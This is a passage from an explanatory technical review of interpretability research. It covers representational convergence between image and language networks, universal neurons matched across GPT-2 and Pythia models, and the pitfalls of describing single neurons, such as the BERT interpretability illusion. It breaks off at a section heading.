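Suppose k is 10 and the pair is a photograph of a lighthouse and its caption. If two of the ten photographs nearest to the lighthouse photograph have captions among the ten nearest to its caption, the pair scores 0.2. For unrelated networks the expected average is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for the 1,024 Wikipedia images that Huh and colleagues used. Better language models scored higher, up to 0.16, so even the best-matched networks shared fewer than two neighbours in ten on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

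"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why networks trained on text and networks trained on images may develop similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more varied tasks leaves less room for networks to differ. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation, if one exists. Finally, training tends to favour simple solutions, which further narrows the range of representations that networks are likely to learn.

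They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. The world consists of separate events, and each event corresponds to exactly one photograph and exactly one piece of text. Some training methods teach a network to recognise which observations occur close together. For these methods, the ideal solution makes the sum of the products of two items' activations equal, up to a constant, to

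log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby events is a and b. If sunsets and beaches each have a probability of 0.1 and the pair has a probability of 0.04, the value is log(0.04/0.01), or about 1.39. The photographs and texts occur exactly as often as the events they depict, so the image network and the text network both arrive at 1.39 for this pair, and likewise for every other pair.

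Huh and colleagues computed which colours occur together in small photographs. The resulting layout of colours resembled both CIELAB, a colour space based on human perception, and the layout from language models. The photograph and language-model layouts are a good candidate for the same geometry with two groundings, since the first came from neighbouring pixels and the second from neighbouring words.

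The argument does not predict matching units, even in the ideal world, because rotating a layer's activations leaves all the sums of products unchanged.

Real captions also fall well short of the ideal, because they leave out most of what is in a photograph. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and found that more detailed captions raised the scores.

### What survived the 2026 reanalyses

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. With a limited number of test items, CKA, one such score, is above zero for two unrelated layers and grows with the number of units. Researchers also usually report the best score over all pairs of layers. Comparing a 24-layer network with a 32-layer one gives 768 pairs, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score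 by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and recorded the best score after each shuffle. If c is the level that only 5% of these scores exceed, an observed score s becomes (s − c)/(1 − c), or zero if s is below c. With s = 0.3 and c = 0.2, for example, the corrected score is 0.125. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. The correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with image networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but for the nearest-neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that as language models become more capable, they increasingly match image networks in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are.

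You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each network, they connected all the items using the set of links with the smallest total length, then counted the links that two networks shared. This agreement also survived the correction and generally rose with capability, but it weakened considerably when they required the shared links to have similar lengths.

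A larger collection of test items does more damage to the hypothesis. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, let the networks choose neighbours from up to 15 million items:

| Collection | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 Wikipedia items | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million web items | 0.001 | 0.008 |

Part of this drop is unsurprising, since agreeing on ten items out of 15 million is a far stricter test than agreeing on ten out of 1,024. But scores for pairs of image networks and pairs of language models fell much less on the same large collections. When Koepke and colleagues set k to 1% of the collection, the scores between image networks and language models stayed stable. The two kinds of network therefore agree on broad categories but disagree on finer similarities.

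Koepke and colleagues use the example of a car to show how the disagreement arises. A small collection may contain only one other car, which is then the nearest neighbour in both networks. In a large collection, the nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose for the image network and a caption about the same model of car for the language model. The networks use different properties of the example, but this doesn't show in a collection with few cars.

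It is less clear whether better language models still move closer to image networks. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer follow the earlier trend when ranked by tests of knowledge and reasoning. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) suggest that poor captions are partly responsible. Across 21 language models, the correlation between performance on a general knowledge test and agreement with an image network was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on careful descriptions written by people. Shortening those descriptions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. However, they used 1,024 items and k = 10, so their result concerns broad similarities.

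Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, treats each caption as a noisy measurement of a scene. Under his assumptions,

observed CKA = corrected CKA × reliability of the image side × reliability of the text side,

where each reliability is at most 1 and rises towards 1 as one averages over more captions or views of the same scene. If the corrected value is 0.4 and the reliabilities are 1 and 0.6, a researcher with single captions observes 0.24. The correction can change which model looks closest to an image network. A small sentence model beat every language model with 7 billion parameters on single captions. After the correction, it fell behind one family of language models on a set of video clips.

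Better captions close only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues used a language model to help write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs, but agreement between the text and image networks stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. When they kept only the three main directions of variation in each network, the similarity tables correlated at 0.75. Including the rest lowered the correlation to 0.55. Networks of the same kind agreed on the remaining directions, so those directions were not just noise.

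Text and image networks still share a coarse organisation, but this does not require the Platonic explanation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that the networks align but calls the Platonic version "unmotivated". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity scores cannot establish what a representation is about. A simpler possible explanation is that people photograph and write about the same categories of things.

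### A map from pictures to words

Joining the two kinds of network provides a different kind of evidence. Merullo and colleagues, cited by Huh and colleagues, fed an image network's activations into a language model through a single linear layer, and the combined system could describe images and answer questions about them. This is stitching across kinds of data. The linear layer learned from images paired with text, so people supplied the correspondence between the two.

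Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, prove that similar geometry limits how much accuracy a join can lose, provided that the receiver's remaining layers do not react too sharply to small changes. The reverse does not hold, as a made-up example shows:

| Item | Image network (2 units) | Text network (2 units) |
|---|---|---|
| lemon | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
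| orange | 1, 0 | 10, 0 |
| bus | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

Multiplying the first unit by 10 turns the image network's activations into the text network's, so a perfect linear map exists. But the lemon's nearest neighbor is the orange in the image network and the bus in the text network. The units correspond here, apart from the rescaling, but if the text network's units were rotated, they would no longer correspond, and a perfect linear map would still exist. Similar geometry, a learnable map and matching units are therefore separate findings, and evidence for either of the first two is only weak evidence for the third.

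Matching images to text without giving the method any known pairs is better evidence, and some researchers have done it. But according to Koepke and colleagues, this has worked only in restricted settings, such as image collections with 100 classes.

### Units that respond to pictures and names

The best-known units that link pictures and words are in CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images from the internet and their captions. CLIP has an image network and a text network, which are trained to give similar outputs for an image and its own caption, and different outputs for mismatched pairs. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes a unit in the image network that responds to photographs of someone in a Spider-Man costume, drawings of the character and pictures of the written word "spider". The paper also describes units for real people, including one for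 Donald Trump.

The image network receives only pixels, so its input for a written name is the shape of the letters. Captions probably explain why one unit responds to such different pictures. A photograph of the costume and the cover of a comic book look quite different, but both are likely to have "Spider-Man" in the caption, and the training rewards similar outputs for them. Training on photographs without captions does much less to make a network connect a masked face with a written name.

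This connection can cause CLIP to misclassify objects. When Goh and colleagues stuck a paper label with the word "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. A test with ordinary photographs would not reveal that writing can override the object. For the same reason, if Dravid and colleagues' method used pictures without writing to match the Spider-Man unit to a unit in a network trained without captions, the match would not show whether the second unit also responds to the written name.

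Suppose that a text-only language model has a unit that is active whenever a passage is about Spider-Man. That unit and the corresponding one in CLIP's image network could both be called "Spider-Man", but they share no possible inputs. Even the written name reaches the image network as pixels and the language model as code numbers for words or parts of words. The text-only unit might respond to "the teenager bitten by a radioactive spider", which CLIP's unit could miss when the words appear in a picture. CLIP's unit responds to images of a red mask with white eyes, which the language model cannot take as input.

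A researcher could compare the two units by running photographs through CLIP and their captions through the language model, then correlating the units' activations. The result would depend heavily on the captions. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs show Spider-Man and the CLIP unit is active for exactly those. If only 60 of their captions mention him, and the text unit is active for exactly those 60, the correlation is about 0.77 even though both units respond correctly to their inputs. The correlation can also be misleadingly high. A text unit for superheroes in general would match the CLIP unit perfectly if Spider-Man were the only superhero in the collection and the caption of every photograph of him named him.

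A high score for whole layers cannot replace this test. Herbst and colleagues found that nearest neighbours overlap more between some separately trained image and language models than between CLIP's two networks. Abdou and colleagues' results on colour in language models also give little evidence that single units encode it, since their linear maps needed 30 to 40 units to come close to the accuracy they reached with all units.

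In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann and colleagues (2023) connected an image network trained without captions to a text-only language model through a linear layer, and trained only that layer. They found single units inside the language model that responded to particular things in the pictures and pushed the output towards the matching words. Changing these units' activations changed the captions. The linear layer's output did not yet correspond to words describing the picture, so much of the translation from image to text happened deeper in the language model.

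These units formed during training on text and came to respond to pictures without any change to their weights. This shows that a text-trained unit can help process pictures once a suitable map exists, but not that the image network has a matching unit, because the joining layer can combine several of that network's units.

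## Matching neurons across separately trained GPT-2 models

Two language models can take the same input, unlike an image network and a text network, so researchers can correlate their neurons directly. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did this with models that shared the GPT-2 design and the same training data, and differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights. Even so, only 1 to 5% of the neurons had a close counterpart in the other models.

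### Four things two networks can share

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four kinds of universality:

- Functional universality means that two networks give the same outputs for the same inputs. For example, two language models might always predict the same next word.
- Algorithmic universality means that they reach the output by the same steps. Two networks that sort lists might use the same sorting method or different ones.
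- Representational universality means that their activations contain the same information, such as how far into the text a word is.
- Implementation universality means that individual components do the same specialised job. For example, each network might have a neuron that activates on French text.

Networks can share some of these without the others. For example, Smith and colleagues' colour and shape networks give the same answers whenever the two cues agree, and layers can match in geometry without matching unit by unit. Neuron matching tests for implementation universality, which Gurnee and colleagues treat as a matter of degree.

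### Correlating every pair of neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each neuron produces one activation per token. Gurnee and colleagues used five copies of GPT2-medium, labelled a to e, and proceeded as follows:

1. Run 100 million tokens through all five models. The text came from the Pile, a collection that includes web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code.
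2. Take a neuron in model a, correlate its activations with those of every neuron in model b, and keep the highest correlation. Do the same for models c, d and e.
3. Repeat step 2 after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other models, much as Bau and colleagues did in their rotation test.
4. For each of the four models, subtract the highest correlation in step 3 from the highest in step 2. The average of the four differences is the neuron's excess correlation.

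The subtraction matters because each model has 98,304 neurons, and the best of so many correlations can be fairly high by chance. If random mixtures of the other model's neurons match a neuron as well as the real neurons do, the other model has the information but no particular neuron for it. For example, a neuron whose best correlations average 0.85 with real neurons and 0.25 with mixtures has an excess correlation of 0.6.

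Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledged was arbitrary. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons met it, or about 1.3%. The share was 4.16% in GPT2-small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a research model of similar size to GPT2-small. Universal neurons had similarly strong matches in all four other models, with the best correlation on average only about 0.1 higher in the most similar model than in the least similar. Best matches also tended to be at similar depths.

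All five models learned from the same text. Gurnee and colleagues chose this design to make matches as likely as possible, and they treat the result as a rough bound on what to expect when networks differ in more than their seed. If only a few per cent of neurons match when the data are identical, a low figure for networks trained on different data is weak evidence about the effect of the data.

The design also means that the matched neurons are not examples of different training data leading to the same function, though they could still rely on different cues. For example, one universal neuron activates in medical text, such as PubMed abstracts. A neuron that relied on medical vocabulary and one that relied on the style of an abstract could have highly correlated activations on the Pile, because medical abstracts have both.

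### What the matched neurons respond to

Gurnee and colleagues inspected many universal neurons by hand, then wrote several hundred automated tests to sort them. Each test labels every token as having some property or not, for instance containing a digit, and measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation the label accounts for. The most common families were:

| Family | What activates the neuron | Where in the network |
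|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or part of a word | Mostly the first two layers |
| Previous token | A property of the token before, such as containing a comma | Most often layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | How far into the text the token is | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | Grammatical features such as negation, plurals and verb forms | Throughout |
| Semantic | Topics or contexts, such as places in Canada or text that isn't in English | Not reported for the family as a whole |

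Some unigram neurons respond most strongly to a single letter and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Gurnee and colleagues found universal neurons of this kind for 18 of the 26 letters.

Universal neurons are also inactive on most tokens and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to one specific thing. The other neurons' activations, before the final function f is applied, typically follow something like a bell curve.

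Many universal neurons have near-duplicates in the same model. The team counted 105 neurons for the token that marks the beginning of a text. Because step 2 allows several neurons in model a to match the same neuron in model b, the number of universal neurons is higher than the number of distinct features the models share.

### What the neurons do to the output

Correlating activations only shows that two neurons fire on the same tokens. To study how neurons affect the model's output, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output weights by the weights that turn the model's final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The product approximates how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's score.

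In the later layers, almost all universal neurons fell into three groups. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a set of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, while suppression neurons lower the scores of such a set. Partition neurons divide the vocabulary in two, for instance by raising the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowering the rest. Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network onwards, but suppression neurons outnumber them at the very end. The pattern was much the same in all five models, and in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

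Suppression neurons show why a neuron's effect on the output needs a separate test. A neuron that suppresses years makes the model less likely to predict a year, but it fires far more often when the next token is a year. Someone who looked only at its activations would probably conclude that it helps the model predict years. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that several prediction and suppression neurons together give the model a better-calibrated estimate than any one of them could.

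They also found neurons with less obvious functions. One neuron in the last layer of GPT2-medium has large output weights but hardly changes the ranking of the next tokens. Just before computing the next-token scores, the model divides its activations by their overall spread. The neuron increases that spread in directions that barely affect the scores, so the division shrinks everything else and the scores move closer together. This makes the model less certain. For example, if two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, the first is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the second, but halving both scores reduces this ratio to e ≈ 2.7. When the researchers fixed the neuron's activation at high values, uncertainty rose, although they noticed cases where it fell.

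Another neuron partly switches off an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens, by directing the head's attention to the beginning-of-text token, which holds little to copy. Gurnee and colleagues identified both neurons by examining a single model's weights, and found a similar uncertainty neuron in GPT2-small. This is weaker evidence of universality than the correlations across five models.

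### Matches during training, and after removal

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT2-small models through training. They measured excess correlation on 5 million tokens at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through:

| Training steps | Neurons above 0.4 | Neurons above 0.5 | Neurons above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
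| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The share changes far more with the choice of threshold than over the last half of this period. Over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, and over 90% in the last two layers. A neuron counts as persisting if it passes the threshold at both checkpoints, even if it switched to another widely shared feature in between.

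Matches start to form well before the first of these checkpoints. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) compared two Pythia-160M models with different seeds. It adapted a method from *Rosetta Neurons*, the 2023 study of image networks, and counted a pair whenever each neuron was the other's closest match. There were 97 such pairs before training, 5,192 after 1,000 steps, 2,905 after 10,000 and 3,156 when training ended at 143,000. Perhaps the count falls after the early peak because both models first learn the same simple statistics of text and then specialise in different ways, but the paper doesn't test this.

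The final count is 8.6% of the model's 36,864 neurons, nearly seven times the share that Gurnee and colleagues reported for Pythia-160M. The methods explain at least part of the gap, since Dravid and colleagues set no minimum correlation and a closest match can still be a poor one. Their method does allow a comparison across sizes, again with two seeds of each model:

| Pythia model | Neurons | Matched pairs | Share of neurons |
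|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31M | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70M | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160M | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410M | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

Larger models have more matched neurons, but these make up a smaller share of the total. Gurnee and colleagues had suspected something like this after finding a smaller share in GPT2-medium than in GPT2-small.

Both teams also removed matched neurons by setting their activations to zero. Nandan and colleagues found that this changed the models' predictions substantially, especially for neurons in the first layer. They also report that removing all the other neurons changed the predictions very little, which is hard to believe if it means roughly 94% of the neurons, and the paper does not explain it. Dravid and colleagues used a clearer control. They compared removing 2,672 matched neurons from Pythia-160M with removing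 the same number of unmatched neurons from the same layers, using five different random selections. Removing the matched neurons made the model much worse at predicting text.

### When the training data differ

Experiments that change only the corpus, language or domain and then match single neurons are hard to find, and there may be none. In 2015, Li, Yosinski and colleagues proposed comparing networks trained on different subsets of the data.

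Dravid and colleagues come closest, because they also matched neurons between model families. Pythia-160M had 2,672 matched pairs with the smallest GPT-2 model, about 15% fewer than with a Pythia-160M trained from another random seed. The two families learned from different text, and GPT-2 saw little computer code, but they also differ in architecture and in how they split text into tokens. If one model splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy" while the other splits it into "unh" and "appy", they share boundaries only at the start and end of the word. In such cases, the method averages each neuron's activations over the whole word before correlating them.

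A drop of only 15% suggests that many matches remain when the corpus changes. However, the count doesn't show whether the remaining matches are as close as those between seeds, or whether they involve the same neurons. The architecture and tokens changed too, so the count also can't show how much of the drop is due to the training text.

Using the Pile, Dravid and colleagues picked a neuron in Pythia-6.9B that responds to JavaScript and has a counterpart in OPT-6.7B, a model from another family. They then used its average activation to pick JavaScript functions out of a different collection, which covered six programming languages. The neuron scored 0.98 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed functions and wrong ones and has a maximum of 1. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript on the Pile, with similar top examples, scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of random selection,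 because it also fired on other web code. The test did not include the OPT counterpart, so it does not show whether that neuron would also tell JavaScript from similar languages.

Studies that vary the language do not compare neurons across separate networks. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) compares the whole representation spaces of BERT models, each trained on only English, Chinese or French, and reports that the spaces share a geometry. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) tracks single neurons across languages, but inside one multilingual model, BLOOM-560M, where all the neurons have the same training history.

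In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) trained small recurrent networks on different tasks. Some learned to read a number of symbols and then produce equally many. Others learned to produce the remainder after dividing that number by four, or the number rounded to the nearest multiple of three. Grant searched each network for directions that carry the number, copied the activity along them from one network into another, and checked whether the output changed accordingly. Each network on its own behaved as if it stored a single number. Between networks trained on different tasks, the number transferred less well than it would have if they had encoded it in the same way. Grant compared groups of directions, so it is unknown whether any single units matched.

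### What a missing match shows

The earliest large matching experiment with image networks helps explain why so many neurons in GPT-2 have no counterpart. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks, close to AlexNet in design, on the same ImageNet photographs from different random starts. All four ended up with an accuracy between 58.6% and 58.9%. The researchers correlated units in the same layer of two networks and looked for the best match for each:

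| Convolutional layer | Units with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

These are plain correlations with no baseline subtracted, so one cannot set them directly against the figures for GPT-2.

For many units, one-to-one matching gave the same partner as matching that let several units share one. Where the results differed, the one-to-one match was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that this happens when networks use different numbers of units for the same thing. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching must pair one face unit with an almost unrelated unit.

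Li and colleagues then tried to predict each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty for using many. An average of 4.7 units was enough for a good prediction in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. They also found small groups, such as four units in each network, that seemed to cover the same features with different individual units. They conclude that networks share low-dimensional spaces of features but not the units that span them.

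Dravid and colleagues give a formula for how much such mixing lowers a correlation. Let s be the variance in a neuron's activation that comes from the shared feature, divided by the variance from everything else. If everything else is unrelated between the two networks, then

correlation = 1 / √((1 + 1/s₁)(1 + 1/s₂)),

where s₁ and s₂ are the values for the two neurons. When both are 4, the correlation is 0.8, and when both are 1, it is 0.5. Now suppose one network has a neuron for the feature alone, so that 1/s₁ is zero, while each neuron that carries it in the other network mixes it equally with fifteen unrelated features, so that s₂ is 1/15. The correlation is 1/√16, or 0.25, and the pair would fail any of the thresholds above. Yet a suitable weighted sum of neurons in the second network may recover the feature exactly.

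A neuron without a match may therefore respond to a feature that the other network lacks or spreads over several neurons. If a weighted sum of the other network's neurons predicts the neuron's activity well, the feature is spread out. Poor predictions are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues got them in the third to fifth layers even without a penalty, and could not tell whether the features were unique to one network or the training of the weighted sums had failed. Gurnee and colleagues regard their low percentages as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most of what a network does, and suggest repeating the experiment on directions found by sparse autoencoders.

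## A BERT neuron whose apparent meaning changes with the text used to test it

Gurnee and colleagues described the neurons in all their GPT-2 models by what activated them on one collection of text, the Pile. A different collection might have produced different descriptions. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activate single neurons in the language model BERT. They found that a neuron could seem to stand for one thing in one collection of text and for something unrelated in another.

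The main example is neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. For each sentence, this layer produces 768 numbers at a marker placed before the first word, and researchers often use these numbers as a summary of the sentence. In this study, a "neuron" is one of these 768 numbers.

| Collection | Sentences | What most activates neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | Questions about what a song means |
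| Wikipedia passages used for question answering | 58,645 | Historical events, in sentences that begin with a date |
| Novels from BookCorpus | 198,085 | Someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |
| Random Wikipedia text | 203,736 | Not described |

Anyone who had only the Quora questions would probably have called this a neuron for song meanings.

### How often people see a pattern

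To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked people to judge sets of ten sentences, with two people judging each set. A set contained either the sentences that most activated a neuron, the sentences that scored highest along a random direction, or sentences picked at random. The judges knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they had been picked at random.

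| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets | Both people saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Score along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Chance | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns mostly differed between collections, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. This average is based on few cases. The counts for the four collections add up to 25, so each of the 25 sets seems to represent one neuron tested on one collection, not one of 25 neurons tested on all four.

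People saw patterns in random directions as often as in neurons, so a clear theme among the top ten sentences is no evidence that a neuron is special. (In the vision networks that Bau and colleagues rotated, by contrast, random directions made much worse detectors than the original units.) Some of the patterns may also have come from the annotators, since one reported an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

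### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion by how BERT arranges sentences. In the space that has the 768 numbers as coordinates, a concept can appear in three ways:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving in that direction leads to more and more sentences about mathematics, for example.
- A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region where one collection's sentences lie.
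- A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which they become more common.

The four collections occupy different regions of BERT's representation space, and a simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's collection with high accuracy. A neuron's top ten sentences therefore come from a different region in each collection. Because BERT puts similar sentences close together, those ten often share a theme whether or not the neuron responds to it. In support of this, the top sentences were closer together in the sets where people saw a pattern than in those where they didn't.

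A few unusual sentences also appear in the top ten for many neurons. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, and a single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. But the illusion remained when the researchers left out the farthest 1%, or even the farthest 10%.

To look for global concepts, they sorted each collection's sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often a given word occurred in each group. They did this for every neuron and 915 words. In any one collection, the word became steadily more or less frequent across the groups for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs had a steady trend in all four collections, but chance would produce this less than once in ten million pairs, so BERT does have some global directions. Of the pairs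 with a steady trend in the novels, only about 7% had one in all four collections. The words with the most such trends were common ones such as "can", "is" and "she", which have little to do with songs.

### One history, several readings

Neuron 221 has several readings because the test sentences change. The network, its weights and its training history stay the same, so differences in training do not explain the readings. BERT learned from Wikipedia and BookCorpus, and those two sources also give different readings, so testing the neuron on text like BERT's training data would not have produced a single reading either.

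The same error can make neurons in two networks look alike when they are not. Suppose neuron A is active for both song questions and dated events, while neuron B in another network is active only for song questions. If 10% of the sentences in a collection are song questions and none are dated events, the two neurons are active on exactly the same sentences and their correlation is 1. If another 10% are dated events, A is active on 20% of the sentences and B on 10%, and the correlation falls to 0.67. Dravid and colleagues' two JavaScript neurons, which looked alike only on the Pile, are a similar case from a real model.

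The choice of test text can also make identical neurons look different. If one researcher tests A on Quora questions and another tests an exact copy of A on Wikipedia passages, one may report a neuron for songs and the other a neuron for dates. This is a particular risk when two networks were trained on different data and each is tested on text from its own training data, because a difference in the text may then look like a difference between the networks. Running the same text through both networks prevents this mistake, but it doesn't prevent the false match between A and B.

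### Two ways for a description to be wrong

A description of a neuron implies that the neuron will be active on inputs that fit the description and inactive on the rest. Looking at the top ten sentences doesn't properly test either claim. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested both in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, using descriptions that GPT-4 had written for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL.

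They sampled 300 neurons from the 0.6% whose descriptions scored highest. On average, 64% of the inputs that fit a description activated the neuron (the precision), and 50% of the inputs that activated the neuron fit the description (the recall). One neuron described as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

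The original scores did not reflect these errors because they were based on only ten excerpts per neuron, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only for "2000" but has the description "2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about every "2001". But if one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is about 0.5%, so the description will almost always get a perfect score.

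Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put 18 such scores into a single framework. Every score compares a list of the neuron's activations on each input with a list marking which inputs contain the concept. Their example is a neuron active for pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The overlap in the last column is the Network Dissection score, with pictures counted instead of pixels.

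| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron responds to pets, the description "animal" scores as well as "pet" on recall, and "dog" scores as well as "pet" on precision. Probably the most common test is to check whether the most activating inputs fit a description, which measures only recall.

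Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks. In one, they randomly removed half of the marks for a concept, which makes the description too narrow. In the other, they added as many random marks as there already were, which makes it too broad. A usable score should get worse both times. They tried this on neurons in vision and language models and counted how often each score fell:

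| Score | Falls when marks are missing | Falls when there are extra marks |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Overlap | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Only five of the 18 scores passed, including overlap and ordinary correlation. Correlation computed on a mix of top and random inputs, the kind of score given to GPT-4's descriptions, failed. Ordinary correlation was also best at distinguishing right descriptions from wrong ones for neurons whose function is known, such as those in a classifier's final layer.

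Oikarinen and colleagues point out that passing these checks is necessary but not sufficient. Even a good score applies only to the inputs used, so a correlation computed on Quora questions alone could still support "song meanings" as the explanation for neuron 221.

One solution is to write inputs designed to disprove the description. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) does this for directions that seem to respond to reasoning. (A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set.) A language model proposes wording that might activate the direction. It then writes text that has this wording but contains no reasoning, and paraphrases passages of reasoning to remove the wording. If the direction is active for the first kind of text and inactive for the second, it responds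 to the wording. Showing a red 7 to a colour network and a shape network tests for cues in much the same way.

### Descriptions based on the output

Even a description that perfectly predicts a neuron's activations doesn't show what effects those activations have. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly criticizes highly activating examples for providing only correlational explanations. Huang and colleagues tested the effects directly. In one task, they took neurons that GPT-4 had linked to locations and copied their activations from a prompt about one country's capital into a prompt about another's to see whether the answer changed accordingly. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random.

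Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, therefore wrote descriptions from the output side. One of their methods lists the words that a neuron's or direction's output weights favour most. Another raises its activation and records which words become more likely. They compared these with ordinary descriptions, which are based on activating texts, in two tests:

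1. In the input test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. The description passes if the first five have a higher average activation.
2. In the output test, the researchers raise the neuron's activation while the model writes. A second language model must then pick out the resulting texts from among three sets, using only the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

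For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, ordinary descriptions passed the input test 86% of the time, compared with 71% and 74% for the two output-based methods. Output-based descriptions did better on the output test. For one group of sparse-autoencoder directions in Gemma-2, they passed 57% and 55% of the time, compared with 49% for ordinary descriptions. Combining both kinds of description generally worked best. The input test is lenient because a description can pass even if only one of the five sentences activates the neuron.

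Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input and output descriptions of 100 directions by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two were similar in 41 cases. In 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and in another 23 the two described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one direction is active in text about business competition and promotes words about war, which fits phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". In the remaining 13, the descriptions had no clear relation. Two neurons in different networks could therefore be active on the same inputs but affect the output differently. For example, both could be active before years, but one could make years less likely, as the neurons in GPT-2 do.

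Output-based descriptions also helped activate "dead" directions, those that no text in the test collection had activated, which made up as much as 29% of some dictionaries for Gemma-2. Using words and sentences suggested by the output, the researchers activated 62% of a sample of dead directions in the model's main stream of activations, but only 9% of those in its feed-forward layers. The directions they activated had looked dead because the collection lacked the right inputs.

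### Neurons with one stable meaning

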